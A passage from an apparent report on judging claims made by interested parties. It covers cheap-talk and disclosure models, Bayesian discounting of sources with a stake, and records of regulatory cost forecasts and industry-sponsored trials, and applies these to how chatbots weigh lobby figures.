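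The Colorado study's summary made this kind of selection by giving only the largest of the study's three estimates of job losses among AI developers. The 1.16 doesn't apply there, because the estimates differ in method and not through random error. But readers can undo the selection by reading the rest of the study, which they couldn't do if the other estimates were unpublished.

A chatbot can end up with an extreme figure even if nobody deliberately selected it. If twenty groups estimate the cost of a rule and journalists write only about the most alarming result, the chatbot's web search will return the highest estimate.

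### What a lobby can convey when talk is free

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that a speaker can send without effort or expense and that nobody can verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information such messages can carry when the speaker and the listener want somewhat different things, in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Jiang (2025) solves the simplest case in *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture slides.

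Let m be the true cost of a rule on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and let 1 stand for $10 billion. A lobby knows m and sends a message. A legislator hears it and chooses y, the cost to plan for. Their payoffs are:

> legislator: −(y − m)²
>
> lobby: −(y − m − b)²

The legislator wants to plan for the true cost, and the lobby wants the plan to exceed that cost by b. If b is 1/20, the excess is $500 million.

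The lobby would not keep reporting the exact cost. If the legislator believed exact figures, a lobby that knew the cost was $4 billion would report $4.5 billion. Once the legislator learned to subtract $500 million, the lobby would add more. Crawford and Sobel proved that the lobby can, in effect, reveal only which of a set of ranges the cost falls in. The legislator then plans for the middle of that range.

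A lobby whose cost is exactly at the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between the two messages, or lobbies with costs close to the boundary would switch messages. Its ideal plan is the boundary plus b, so the midpoints of the two ranges must be equally far from that plan. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives the same condition as Jiang, which implies that each range is 4b longer than the one below it.

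With b at 1/20, each range is 0.2 longer than the last. Three ranges have lengths L, L + 0.2 and L + 0.4, and they must add up to 1, so L is about 0.13. The lobby can therefore convey that the cost is between 0 and 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or between 0.47 and 1. Four ranges won't fit, because the extra lengths alone would add up to 1.2, which is more than 1.

In dollars, the boundaries are about $1.3 billion and $4.7 billion. If the lobby announces a cost of $6.284 billion, a legislator who understands its incentives learns only that the cost is above $4.7 billion. The extra digits add no information because the lobby could have announced an equally exact number for any cost in the top range.

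Other biases give different results. The last column below is the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives large errors more weight:

| Lobby's bias | Most messages it can convey | Legislator's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 7 | $0.6 billion |
| $500 million | 3 | $1.3 billion |
| $1 billion | 2 | $1.8 billion |
| $2.5 billion or more | 1, so nothing | $2.9 billion |

A moderately biased lobby can thus be quite useful. Three vague messages cut the legislator's typical error by more than half compared with hearing nothing. The ranges also widen towards the top, so the lobby's low figures are more informative than its high ones. Jiang describes a related result by the economists Morgan and Stocken, who found that when investors are unsure whether a stock analyst shares their interests, the analyst's recommendations can credibly convey bad news about a company but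 not good news.

These numbers are the best case, because there is always another stable outcome, called babbling, in which the speaker's messages are meaningless and the listener ignores them (Sobel 2007, *Cheap Talk*). Policy fights can also be less favourable than the model assumes. The lobby above wants the legislator to believe a cost slightly higher than the truth, but a group that wants to defeat a rule may want everyone to believe the highest possible cost, whatever the truth is. Wolitzky notes that cheap talk conveys nothing when the speaker always prefers the same one of two actions.

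Even such a speaker may give useful information about comparisons. Wolitzky gives an example from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two products and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which product sells, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Likewise, a trade group that would gain equally from the repeal of either of two rules has little reason to lie about which costs more, even if it inflates both totals. But if the group would gain even a little more from one repeal, it will probably say that rule costs more.

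### When silence is evidence

Some speakers, such as a company with audited accounts, can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed this situation in 1981, as Navin Kartik recounts in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, and it leads to a very different conclusion from cheap talk. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has a low lifetime cost. A sensible buyer would wonder which charts the salesman didn't bring.

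Suppose a rule would cost each company between nothing and $100 million, with all amounts equally likely. The companies oppose the rule, and each can prove its cost by opening its ledgers. If legislators assumed that a silent company had the average cost of $50 million, every company with a higher cost would open its ledgers. The companies still silent would then average $25 million, so those with costs between $25 million and $50 million would open theirs too. This would continue until only companies with almost no costs stayed silent. Economists call this process *unravelling*. If it worked perfectly, readers would have reason to doubt a company that claimed a ruinous cost but kept the supporting data confidential.

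Inferring a low figure from silence often works imperfectly. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) give two reasons: disclosure may be expensive, and the speaker may have no data. Suppose opening its ledgers would help a company's competitors, and the company would accept that harm only to raise legislators' estimate of its costs by at least $10 million. Companies with costs below $20 million would then stay silent, and legislators should assume about $10 million for each of them. If disclosure is free but half of all companies have never measured their costs, silence should lower the estimate only from $50 million to about $41 million.

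Listeners also have to notice what is missing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. A chatbot summarising a single document could easily make the same mistake, because the missing data is not in the text.

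A speaker has much less excuse for withholding a method than for withholding data. A company may have good commercial reasons to keep its ledgers private, but anyone who calculated a figure must have some working, and publishing it usually takes little effort. When Crenshaw and Richards did not explain the 0.17% fall in small businesses' AI investment, for instance, a lack of data could not have been the reason. An article for general readers may leave out working to save space, so the omission is only mild evidence against the figure. If someone asked for the working and the Chamber refused, that would be stronger evidence.

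A chatbot can also learn more by comparing what a speaker tells different audiences than by relying on one statement alone. Jiang cites work by the accounting researcher Gigler on managers who want investors to hear good news and competitors to hear bad news. A company in a policy debate may have a similar problem if it wants legislators to think a rule would be ruinous and shareholders to think it would be manageable.

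### Working out a speaker's motives

The 95% and 70% for the lobby were guesses. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, show how a listener could derive such numbers from the speaker's motives. Let R_L(a) be what the listener gains from taking an action a, and R_S(a) what the speaker gains if the listener takes it. The speaker cares about a mixture of the two:

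> R_joint(a) = λ R_L(a) + (1 − λ) R_S(a)

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure selfishness to 1 for pure altruism. The speaker then chooses what to say, u, with this probability:

> P_S(u) ∝ exp[ β × Σ R_joint(a) × π(a | u) ]

The sum runs over all the actions, and π(a | u) is the chance that a trusting listener who hears u takes action a. A higher β means the speaker more reliably picks the statement that serves its goals. P_S is a reporting policy, and a vigilant listener uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards from it:

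> P(R_L | u) ∝ P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ) × P(R_S) × P(R_L) × P(λ)

The listener estimates how likely the speaker would be to give this advice if the action were good for the listener and if it were not. Both estimates average over the listener's uncertainty about the speaker's gains and benevolence.

For example, suppose exactly one of two bills, A or B, would benefit a senator's constituents, with even odds. An adviser who knows which one recommends A. If β is 10, as in the simulations by Oktar and colleagues, and a trusting listener would always follow the advice, the equations give the following probabilities that A really is the better bill:

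| Adviser's benevolence (λ) | Adviser has no stake | Adviser gains from A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 67% |
| 0.8 | over 99% | over 99% |

The same stake makes a recommendation worthless if the adviser is mostly selfish but hardly affects its value if the adviser is mostly benevolent. The percentages are so high because the model assumes the adviser always knows which bill is better. Since the model covers only motives, a real discount also has to allow for honest mistakes.

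Oktar and colleagues tested these ideas on 77 US adults. Each participant imagined a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend and a romantic partner recommending a credit card, for a referral bonus of nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants thought less of the card as the bonus rose, and the drop was smaller for people they considered more altruistic. When the recommendation came from a stranger, ratings fell below the neutral midpoint, so participants suspected that the card was bad for them. The researchers' simulation had not allowed for that. If the bonus were unrelated to the card's quality, a paid recommendation should at worst have had no effect, so ratings below neutral make sense only if people think bad cards tend to pay higher bonuses, which they may well do.

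*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* extends the model and reports two larger experiments. In one, 626 US adults judged advice about credit cards, houses and medicines. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.94 or higher in all three settings. However, a crude rule that subtracted the speaker's incentive from the speaker's benevolence explained the answers about as well, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that people reason as the equations describe.

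The other experiment, with 555 people, distinguished between the two explanations by making the speaker and listener gain together, for example by having them split the referral bonus equally. A larger incentive now increased trust, as the model predicts, whereas the subtraction rule predicts a decrease. In every setting, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the average answers, and the subtraction rule's had a negative correlation. The researchers excluded 83 people who had not understood that the rewards were linked, so the result applies to listeners who understand the incentives.

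The size of a speaker's stake matters less than its direction. An insurer that covers harm caused by AI systems has a large stake in its estimate of that harm, but it loses money if it bases premiums on an estimate that is too low. The amount a company budgets to comply with a rule is better evidence than the amount it quotes to a legislature, because errors in its budget cost the company money.

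### Updating on the claim and the source together

A reader is often unsure how reliable a speaker is, and the figure itself is a clue. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), model a reader who updates both beliefs at once. In their simplest version, a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable source ignores the truth and makes the claim with a fixed probability a. Let h be the reader's initial probability that the claim is true and r the initial probability that the source is reliable. After hearing the claim, the reader should believe:

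> probability that the claim is true = h × [r + a(1 − r)] / [hr + a(1 − r)]
>
> probability that the source is reliable = hr / [hr + a(1 − r)]

Suppose a reader thinks a trade group has a 50% chance of being reliable, that an unreliable group would report a high cost 90% of the time whatever the true cost, and that there is a 20% chance the cost is high. If the group reports a high cost, the probability that the cost is high rises to 35%, and the probability that the group is reliable falls to 18%. If the group reports a low cost, against its interest, the probability that the cost is high falls to 2%, and the probability that the group is reliable rises to 89%.

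The reader's lower trust in the group also applies to its next figure. If the group later reports that a different rule would be expensive too, and the reader again starts at a 20% probability that this is true, the report raises that probability only to 24%.

This process can go badly wrong because readers judge sources by their own prior beliefs. In the model, trust falls whenever the reader's prior probability for a claim is lower than the probability that an unreliable source would make it. A reader who starts out wrong about the costs of regulation will lose trust in the groups that report them correctly, and will then learn less from those groups' later figures. An AI model whose training data leaned towards one side of a debate could wrongly lose trust in every party on the other side. When a party has made forecasts that anyone could check, their accuracy is a safer basis for judging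 its reliability than the plausibility of its claims.

### Arguments and testimony

One objection is that lowering confidence in a figure because of the speaker's stake is an ad hominem fallacy. A claim isn't false just because a lobbyist made it, and attacking the speaker doesn't answer the argument.

The warning is right about arguments. CCIA multiplied 15% by 20% and got 3%, which is correct no matter who funds CCIA. But when a company says a rule would raise its costs by 12% and doesn't release its accounts, there is no argument to assess, only the company's word. How much that word counts as evidence depends on whether the company would have said the same thing if the truth were different. Courts consider a witness's motives for the same reason.

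The discount should therefore shrink as the reader checks more. If an independent auditor confirmed the 12% from the ledgers, the company's stake would be almost irrelevant to that number. CCIA's stake still matters for the unsourced 20% in its estimate. It may also matter for what CCIA left out, since checking every step of a published argument doesn't show which other arguments the speaker chose not to publish.

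Treating the stake as evidence that the claim is false would still be a fallacy. In the lobby example, the report raised confidence in the figure even though the stake reduced the increase from 47 percentage points to about 5.

### Experts with a stake

Interested parties also often know the most. A hospital group knows what its software costs, and an AI company knows what its unreleased models can do. A chatbot that favors neutral sources may end up relying on people who know less about the subject.

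The likelihood ratio already accounts for this because it depends on the speaker's knowledge as well as honesty. A neutral commentator who knows little about an industry might call the cost high 55% of the time when it is high and 45% of the time when it isn't. Hearing this commentator call the cost high would raise the probability that it is high from 20% to only 23%, slightly less than hearing it from the lobby would. Similarly, in the cheap-talk model, a legislator who listens to a lobby with a $500 million bias has a typical error of $1.3 billion, and many unbiased outsiders would make larger errors.

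It is best to ask a well-informed party for the information it has little reason to distort. A trade group's list of the tasks a rule would require is probably more reliable than its estimate of the total cost, and other people can price the tasks. When an AI company says its model is safe, or a critic says the model is dangerous, a description of how they tested it is usually more useful than the verdict.

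### Stakes on both sides

Nearly everyone in a policy debate has a stake. Campaigners need donations and attention, academics defend their earlier work, and officials defend their proposals. People also find stakes easier to see in their opponents. Oktar and colleagues suggest that this could help explain polarisation, since two partisans who hear the same testimony will draw different conclusions if each assumes the other side's sources are selfish. They did not test that idea in their credit card experiment.

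Figures can still be informative when every side has a stake, though predictable claims from opposing sides can cancel out. Suppose a campaign group supports the rule and mirrors the lobby, reporting a low cost 95% of the time when the cost is low and 70% of the time when it is high. If the lobby reports "high" and the campaigners report "low", the two likelihood ratios cancel and the probability stays at 20%. A chatbot presenting both claims would be right to say that together they don't change the estimate.

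If the campaigners also report "high", against their own interest, the probability rises to 67%, the same as after the neutral analyst's report. This holds only if the two groups worked separately. If both took their number from the same study, their agreement shows only that neither could find a way to dismiss it, which is still some evidence for the number.

Treating interested parties consistently is harder than doing the arithmetic. To avoid accounting for stakes on only one side, a model can write down the probabilities it assigns to a lobby's reports, then check whether it would assign the same ones to reports from a campaign group with a similar stake and similar knowledge. The same check applies to reports from the company that built the model.

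### What reputation and liability restrain

A last objection is that organisations can't exaggerate freely, because false figures damage their reputations and may be illegal. Many people also dislike lying, and in an experiment on biased recommendations, Chung and Harbaugh found that most participants showed a limited aversion to it. Making the experts' incentives transparent could improve communication, but it did not guarantee unbiased advice.

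Economists have added such penalties to the cheap-talk model. Suppose the lobby's payoff falls by k(x − m)² when it publishes x and the truth is m, so that larger lies bring larger penalties. If there is no upper limit on the figures, one stable outcome is that the lobby exaggerates by b/k, where b is its bias, and the legislator subtracts the same amount. A lobby with a $500 million bias exaggerates by $500 million if k is 1 and by $125 million if k is 4. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes earlier research which found that such outcomes can reveal the truth completely.

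Penalties therefore make a figure much more informative than cheap talk, and even its exact value can now be informative. The lobby still exaggerates, though, and only a reader who knows roughly by how much can correct for it. A chatbot that repeats the published number because the organisation "has a reputation to protect" would overstate the true value by b/k every time.

The penalties are also weakest for the kinds of figure common in policy debates. Jiang notes that US law gives company managers a "safe harbor" for earnings forecasts, so they may risk less by lying in forecasts than in disclosures that others can verify. Reputation has a similar limit as a deterrent. Blume and colleagues describe a model by the economist Olszewski in which a speaker who cares enough about seeming honest always tells the truth, but that model assumes the listener also has private information. A trade group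 risks embarrassment if it publishes a false count of federal contracts, because anyone can look up the official total. It risks far less with an estimate of what the economy would have gained under a law that Congress never passed.

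## How accurate have interested parties' figures been?

It is better to base a discount for an interested party's figure on how accurate similar figures proved to be than on a guessed percentage. Such figures have rarely been compared with outcomes, and the most useful comparisons cover US regulations and clinical trials. The figures have often erred in the direction that suited the speaker, but the size of the error has varied so much that the record supports only a wide range for the discount.

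### Forecast and actual costs of regulation

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the forecast costs of 28 rules with later assessments. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. Nearly all of the US federal rules came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). For those two agencies, forecasts of *unit* cost, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, were too low about as often as too high.

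An estimate of total cost can be wrong even when the estimate of unit cost is right, because the total also depends on how many companies comply and how much pollution they remove. Suppose an agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, for a total of $20 million. If only half the plants comply, the total is $10 million and the public gets only half the benefit, even though the agency was right about the cost per plant. Similarly, OSHA's consultant expected three steel companies to spend about $91 million to comply with the agency's 1976 rule on coke ovens, but a later survey found that they had spent $5 million to $7 million, largely because they had not fully complied.

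Estimates of unit costs were consistently too high for one group of rules, those using economic incentives such as tradable pollution permits. Such rules let companies choose the cheapest way to cut pollution, which is hard for anyone to predict.

All these forecasts came from agencies. Harrington and colleagues left out industry's because companies might overstate costs strategically, so a chatbot can't cite the 14 out of 28 as evidence about lobbies. The evidence on industry is thinner. In the 1999 working version of their paper, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson describe a 1980 study in which the consultancy Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett found that EPA forecasts of capital spending ranged from 26% below the actual amount to 156% above it. Industry's overestimates were somewhat larger, though the study relied on broad industry totals that are hard to interpret.

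They also give one direct comparison. In 1994, California's air regulator predicted that technology for low-emission vehicles would add $114 to the cost of a car, and industry predicted $788. A 1998 survey put the actual cost at $83, so the regulator's prediction was 1.4 times the actual cost and industry's was 9.5 times. However, the regulator ran the survey itself and had an interest in showing that its rule was cheap.

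The EPA partly funded the researchers' work, and Morgenstern was on leave from a post there. Their results also favour regulators, because they contradict the charge that agencies systematically understate costs to get rules approved. But the working version lists the evidence for each rule, so readers can check the judgements. A reader who did so would catch a slip in the paper, because the abstract says that total costs were underestimated for six rules while the table of results lists two. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011), an EPA working paper, questions whether agencies tend to overestimate costs.

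### Vinyl chloride

Campaigners often cite the US vinyl chloride rule as proof that industry exaggerates. Vinyl chloride is a gas used to make PVC plastic, and by 1974 doctors had linked it to a rare liver cancer in workers. OSHA proposed to ban any detectable exposure. Manufacturers called this impossible, and Rolman (1974) reported in *Vinyl Chloride Costs On Safety Seen High* that they predicted 2.2 million jobs would disappear if production shut down. The Labor Department replied that the standard would not stop production, although it might threaten some marginal firms.

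The final rule allowed an average of one part per million over an eight-hour shift, compared with 500 before that April. The main plants complied within about 18 months, partly because a new "stripping" process, on the market within a year, reduced exposure while improving production. OSHA's own technical consultant had put the total cost at about $1 billion. Harrington and colleagues report that the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, later estimated that companies had spent $228 million to $278 million, about a quarter of the consultant's figure.

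The 2.2 million figure is harder to judge because it described a shutdown that never happened, so the outcome can't show whether a shutdown would have cost that many jobs. The industry's claim that plants could not meet so strict a standard did prove false. Public Citizen's *It's an Outrage* (2013), a report by a campaign group, lists the prediction in a table as "Up to 2.2 million jobs would be lost" and doesn't mention the shutdown. The table is fair to the industry's general message, since the industry did argue that the proposal would force plants to close. But it omits the condition attached to the figure, as happened with Colorado's 40,000 jobs, and this time the omission helps supporters of regulation.

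### Studies paid for by companies

Medicine has the most evidence on how funding affects results, because researchers can compare thousands of trials. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60% of the other studies found that a product worked, about 76% of sponsored ones would.

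The 1.27 measures how often results were favourable, not how much sponsored studies exaggerate a drug's effect, so a model that cut every company's figure by 27% would be misusing it. The gap might arise partly because companies test more promising drugs.

Comparing similar trials reduces this problem. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues grouped 4,936 trials by treatment question in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. In a preliminary analysis of about a fifth of them, commercially funded trials gave odds ratios 0.90 times those of comparable trials (0.84 to 0.96), where lower means a larger apparent benefit. So if independent trials found that a drug cut the odds of a heart attack by 20%, comparable commercial trials would find a cut of about 28%. The difference is real but too small to justify ignoring commercial trials.

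Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared psychiatric trials that tested the same combinations of drugs but had different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer paid for the trial. Selective publication was an important reason, while differences in the trials' observable features did not explain the gap. Oostrom suggests that registering trials in advance may reduce the problem. The same problem arises when a trade association publishes only the highest of several honest estimates.

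Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, argues that no one has shown convincingly that industry money introduces systematic error, or identified a clear mechanism by which it would. If sponsors chose better drugs to test, their good results would deserve full weight. Oostrom's comparison makes that explanation less likely for psychiatric drugs, because it compared results for the same drugs.

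The Cochrane review also found that sponsored studies were more often properly blinded, meaning that patients or researchers did not know who received which treatment, and were no worse on other standard measures of quality. However, their conclusions matched their results less often. For example, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that, in animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol, independent researchers found larger benefits than industry did. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies had conclusions favouring the drug, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones. A model that reads the results section will be less exposed to the sponsor's influence than one that reads only the conclusion.

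Economic evaluations resemble the figures in policy debates more closely, and they are less reassuring. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reports that every company-sponsored study found the sponsor's statin good value, even against competing statins. Where two manufacturers each found their own drug better value than the other's for the same patients, at least one was wrong. When every sponsored study reaches the same conclusion, a reader learns almost nothing from another that does so.

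### Figures without an origin

Some figures can't be compared with an outcome because nobody knows where they came from. For years, companies, journalists and officials quoted an FBI estimate that counterfeiting costs US businesses $200 billion to $250 billion a year. In *Intellectual Property* (2010), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found the figure in a 2002 press release but could not trace it to any data or method, according to excerpts published by KEI, an advocacy group. Widely quoted estimates from US Customs and Border Protection and the Federal Trade Commission had the same problem, according to Public Knowledge's *Federal Researchers Point to Problems With Piracy Numbers*. Public Knowledge campaigns against what it sees as unsupported claims by copyright owners, but it acknowledges that GAO still considered counterfeiting a significant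 problem.

GAO did not show that the true losses were smaller. It explained that estimates depend heavily on the *substitution rate*, the share of buyers of fakes who would otherwise have bought the genuine product. Suppose people buy a million fake handbags and the real one costs $300. The maker loses $300 million in sales if all of them would have bought the real bag, but only $15 million if one in twenty would have. An estimate that doesn't disclose this rate could be far too high or far too low, and a model has no basis for correcting it. The FBI figure should therefore barely change the model's estimate.

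The figure remained in use after the finding. *Are Counterfeiting and Piracy Serious Problems?*, a page on a US government website, repeats the $200 billion to $250 billion figure beside seizure data for fiscal year 2010, which ended more than five months after GAO published its report. A chatbot that trusts any address ending in ".gov" would treat the page as confirmation of the figure.

Estimates of the total cost of federal regulation have similar weaknesses. The economists Mark Crain and Thomas Hopkins put it at $843 billion for 2000. For environmental rules, they took the top of an official range of $96 billion to $170 billion and raised it further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Regulations*. A later estimate of $1.75 trillion, which the government's Small Business Administration commissioned, covered costs but no benefits. In *Analysis of an Estimate of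 the Total Costs of Federal Regulations*, the Congressional Research Service reports that the researchers said the agency had not asked for benefits. The researchers also kept their data and calculations private, apparently even from the agency, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours stronger regulation.

### When interested parties were right, or too low

One interested party at the vinyl chloride hearings made a prediction that proved correct. Peter Bommarito, president of the United Rubber Workers, said that companies could alter older plants to meet the standard, according to a Wall Street Journal report from that week. His members' health and jobs were both at stake.

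Four years later, industry's claims held up better in a similar dispute. OSHA set a limit on lead in workplace air and expected smelters to meet it mainly through new equipment and processes. Companies challenged the rule in court, but the judges accepted OSHA's view that the technology was feasible. By 1994, the processes OSHA had counted on had not materialized and lead levels in the air still exceeded the limit, though weak enforcement may have contributed. Still, a model that dismissed every industry claim of infeasibility because of the vinyl chloride case would have been wrong about lead.

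Agencies have underestimated costs too. Harrington and colleagues mention that a US rule requiring an extra brake light on cars cost about twice the official forecast. They left it out of their sample because it was neither an environmental nor a workplace rule.

Governments promoting their own projects have an incentive to make costs look low. Harrington and colleagues cite Pickrell's study of rail projects in eight US cities, which found that local officials "grossly" overestimated ridership and underestimated construction and operating costs. Federal subsidies favoured expensive rail systems over buses. A model that habitually revised all cost estimates downwards would make such underestimates worse.

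### Turning a record into a range

Suppose a workplace safety agency forecasts that a new rule will cost companies $200 million a year, and a user asks a chatbot what it will really cost. The working version by Harrington and colleagues gives forecasts and outcomes for seven earlier OSHA rules that can be put in the same form:

| OSHA rule | Forecast | Actual | Actual as a share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
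| Asbestos, 1972 | about $150 million a year | about $75 million a year | 50% |
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | $1 billion | $228–278 million | about 25% |
| Coke ovens, 1976 (three companies) | $91 million | $5–7 million | about 7% |
| Cotton dust, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | 30% |
| Lead, 1978 (capital spending) | $150 million | $20 million | 13% |
| Ethylene oxide, 1984 (hospitals) | $23.7 million a year | slightly more | just over 100% |
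| Formaldehyde, 1987 (foundries) | $11.4 million a year | $6.0 million a year | 53% |

The model should establish what the user wants to know before calculating an estimate. Coke ovens and lead have the lowest shares largely because companies did not do what OSHA had planned, so those two rules should be excluded if the user wants to know what compliance would cost. The remaining five shares range from 25% to just over 100%, with a median of 50%. Applied to the new forecast, they give a range of about $50 million to a little over $200 million, with a median of $100 million.

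There is a simple way to judge how much confidence such a range deserves. If the new rule resembles the old ones, its share is equally likely to fall into any of the six gaps around the five past shares: below the lowest, above the highest, or in one of the four gaps between them. The chance that it falls inside the range is therefore four in six, or 67%. In general:

> chance that the next case falls within the range of n past cases = (n − 1) / (n + 1)

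A chatbot that answered "$100 million" would hide a one-in-three chance that the true cost lies outside even the wide range. If the user instead wants to know what companies will actually spend, the calculation should include all seven rules. The range then starts at about $13 million, and its chance of containing the answer rises to 75%.

A single past case supports little, however striking it is. The formula gives zero for one case, because one case has no range. If an industry group forecast $900 million for the same rule, the model would do better to start from the agency's forecast and its longer record, then look for costs that the group had included and the agency had missed. That would be more reliable than dividing the group's figure by 9.5, the ratio from the low-emission vehicles case, to get $95 million.

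A model should not discount the result further for the agency's stake. The past forecasts came from an agency with the same kind of stake, so the shares already reflect its effect, along with honest mistakes.

### Why the record can mislead

Few forecasts are checked. Agencies have little reason to revisit old estimates and may be embarrassed by what they find. For the working version of their study, Harrington and colleagues consulted more than 50 experts and ended up with 25 rules, after finding that several recommended cases had no detailed evidence. Eight of the 25 used economic incentives, which are rare among regulations but popular with the economists who do such studies. Since the costs of those rules tend to be overestimated, the sample may make forecasts look less accurate than they usually are.

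If a trade group correctly warns that a rule would be ruinous and legislators drop the rule, no one observes what it would have cost. Researchers can therefore check only the warnings that policymakers disbelieved or whose predicted costs they decided to accept, and these warnings may be less accurate than the rest.

Rules also change after companies forecast their costs. One study that Harrington and colleagues cite found that officials had made cost-saving changes to all twelve rules it examined. A company that predicted high costs for a draft may have been right about the draft, and its prediction may have helped to soften the final rule. The vinyl chloride industry, for example, was attacking a proposed ban on any detectable exposure, but the final rule limited average exposure over a shift.

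Companies find cheaper methods too, and delay gives them more time. When the United States was preparing to phase out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, companies spent two years looking for substitutes while officials wrote the rule. An early forecast could have been accurate if the ban had taken effect immediately. Some adaptations need no new technology. Officials once estimated that a limit on a toxic chemical in beef would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Farmers took precautions and had to destroy only three.

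Even within one programme, a forecast's apparent accuracy can depend on which figures are compared, so people can choose the comparison that suits their view of industry or regulators. In the 1990s, the United States introduced tradable permits for sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Early industry forecasts ran as high as $1,500 a ton, ten times the price of about $150 at which permits later sold. The forecast that best matched the permits on sale was $250, twice the matching price of about $125. An official forecast of the first phase's total annual cost, $450 million to $860 million, was accurate, since later studies found $726 million and $832 million.

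Small samples make estimates of sponsorship bias imprecise. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of 23 others, a ratio of 17 (confidence interval 2 to 127). When reviews that did not disclose their funding were left out, the comparison group's share rose to one in ten and the ratio fell to 7.5 (confidence interval 1 to 52).

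Advocates also compile their own sets of past cases for comparison. The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard* belongs to a collection of industry warnings that campaigners consider false alarms. A model that used this collection to estimate how often industry warnings prove wrong would find that nearly all of them do, because the campaigners selected warnings they considered false.

The likely range for the true cost behind the $200 million forecast depends heavily on the comparison class. Agencies' cost forecasts seem to have improved since 1981, so a model might use only the two most recent OSHA rules, ethylene oxide and formaldehyde. That would give a range of about $105 million to a little over $200 million, but a range based on two cases has only a one-in-three chance of containing the true cost. Using the EPA forecasts from the 1980 consultancy study would give $78 million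 to $270 million. A Canadian water-monitoring rule that cost 17% more than forecast would give $233 million, and California's permits for nitrogen oxides, which traded at about a sixth of the predicted price, would give $32 million. A model can avoid picking a convenient answer by choosing the comparison class before calculating, telling the user which class it chose, and trying at least one other reasonable class. If the two ranges differ widely, the model should report a range that covers both.

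## Do models mistake precision and technical language for evidence?

Readers can rarely compare a figure with a record of similar forecasts, so they also judge it by how it looks. The Senate staff's figure of 3,310,372 jobs in fast food and counter service rests on ChatGPT's predictions, but it sounds more like a count than "about 3 million jobs" would. AI models respond to similar cues. In the most detailed experiment so far, describing a sensible method made a source much more influential, and statistics added to its influence even when they could not be right.

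### Why people trust exact numbers

An exact number is often a sign that the speaker knows the figure. Suppose people who know a figure state it exactly 60% of the time, and people who are guessing give an exact number 20% of the time. An exact answer then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so a listener who thought the speaker had a 50% chance of knowing should raise that to 75%. But a spreadsheet prints every digit whether its inputs are measurements or guesses, so the exactness of its output has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no information about which they were.

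Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011), in *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, found that precision is a real but weak sign of accuracy. They had 40 people read 40 facts with four-digit answers and then recall 20 of them. People's more exact answers tended to be more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.22. However, the seven people who never rounded were off by 23.3% on average, compared with 12.6% for everyone else. These seven seem to have filled in digits they didn't remember.

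Listeners rely on exactness when judging how confident a speaker is and choosing whose advice to take. In 2014, the psychologists Jerez-Fernández, Angulo and Oppenheimer showed people other participants' supposed answers to geography questions. People judged someone who had answered "20.85 miles" to be more confident than someone who had answered "21 miles", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*. In a second experiment, which InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* also describes, 163 people guessed product prices with advice from audience members. They preferred advisers who had suggested prices like $63 to those who had suggested $60.

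The effect of precision depends on who gives the figure. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, told people the price of a DVD drive and asked what the shop had paid for it. When the shop gave the price, people guessed $8.20 below a round price of $30 but only $4.70 below an exact price of $29.75. When a computer program had supposedly calculated the price, exactness made no reliable difference. The researchers' earlier work found that exactness also stops mattering when the speaker seems self-interested, untrustworthy or incompetent. People therefore already discount precision from an interested party, at least when they notice the interest.

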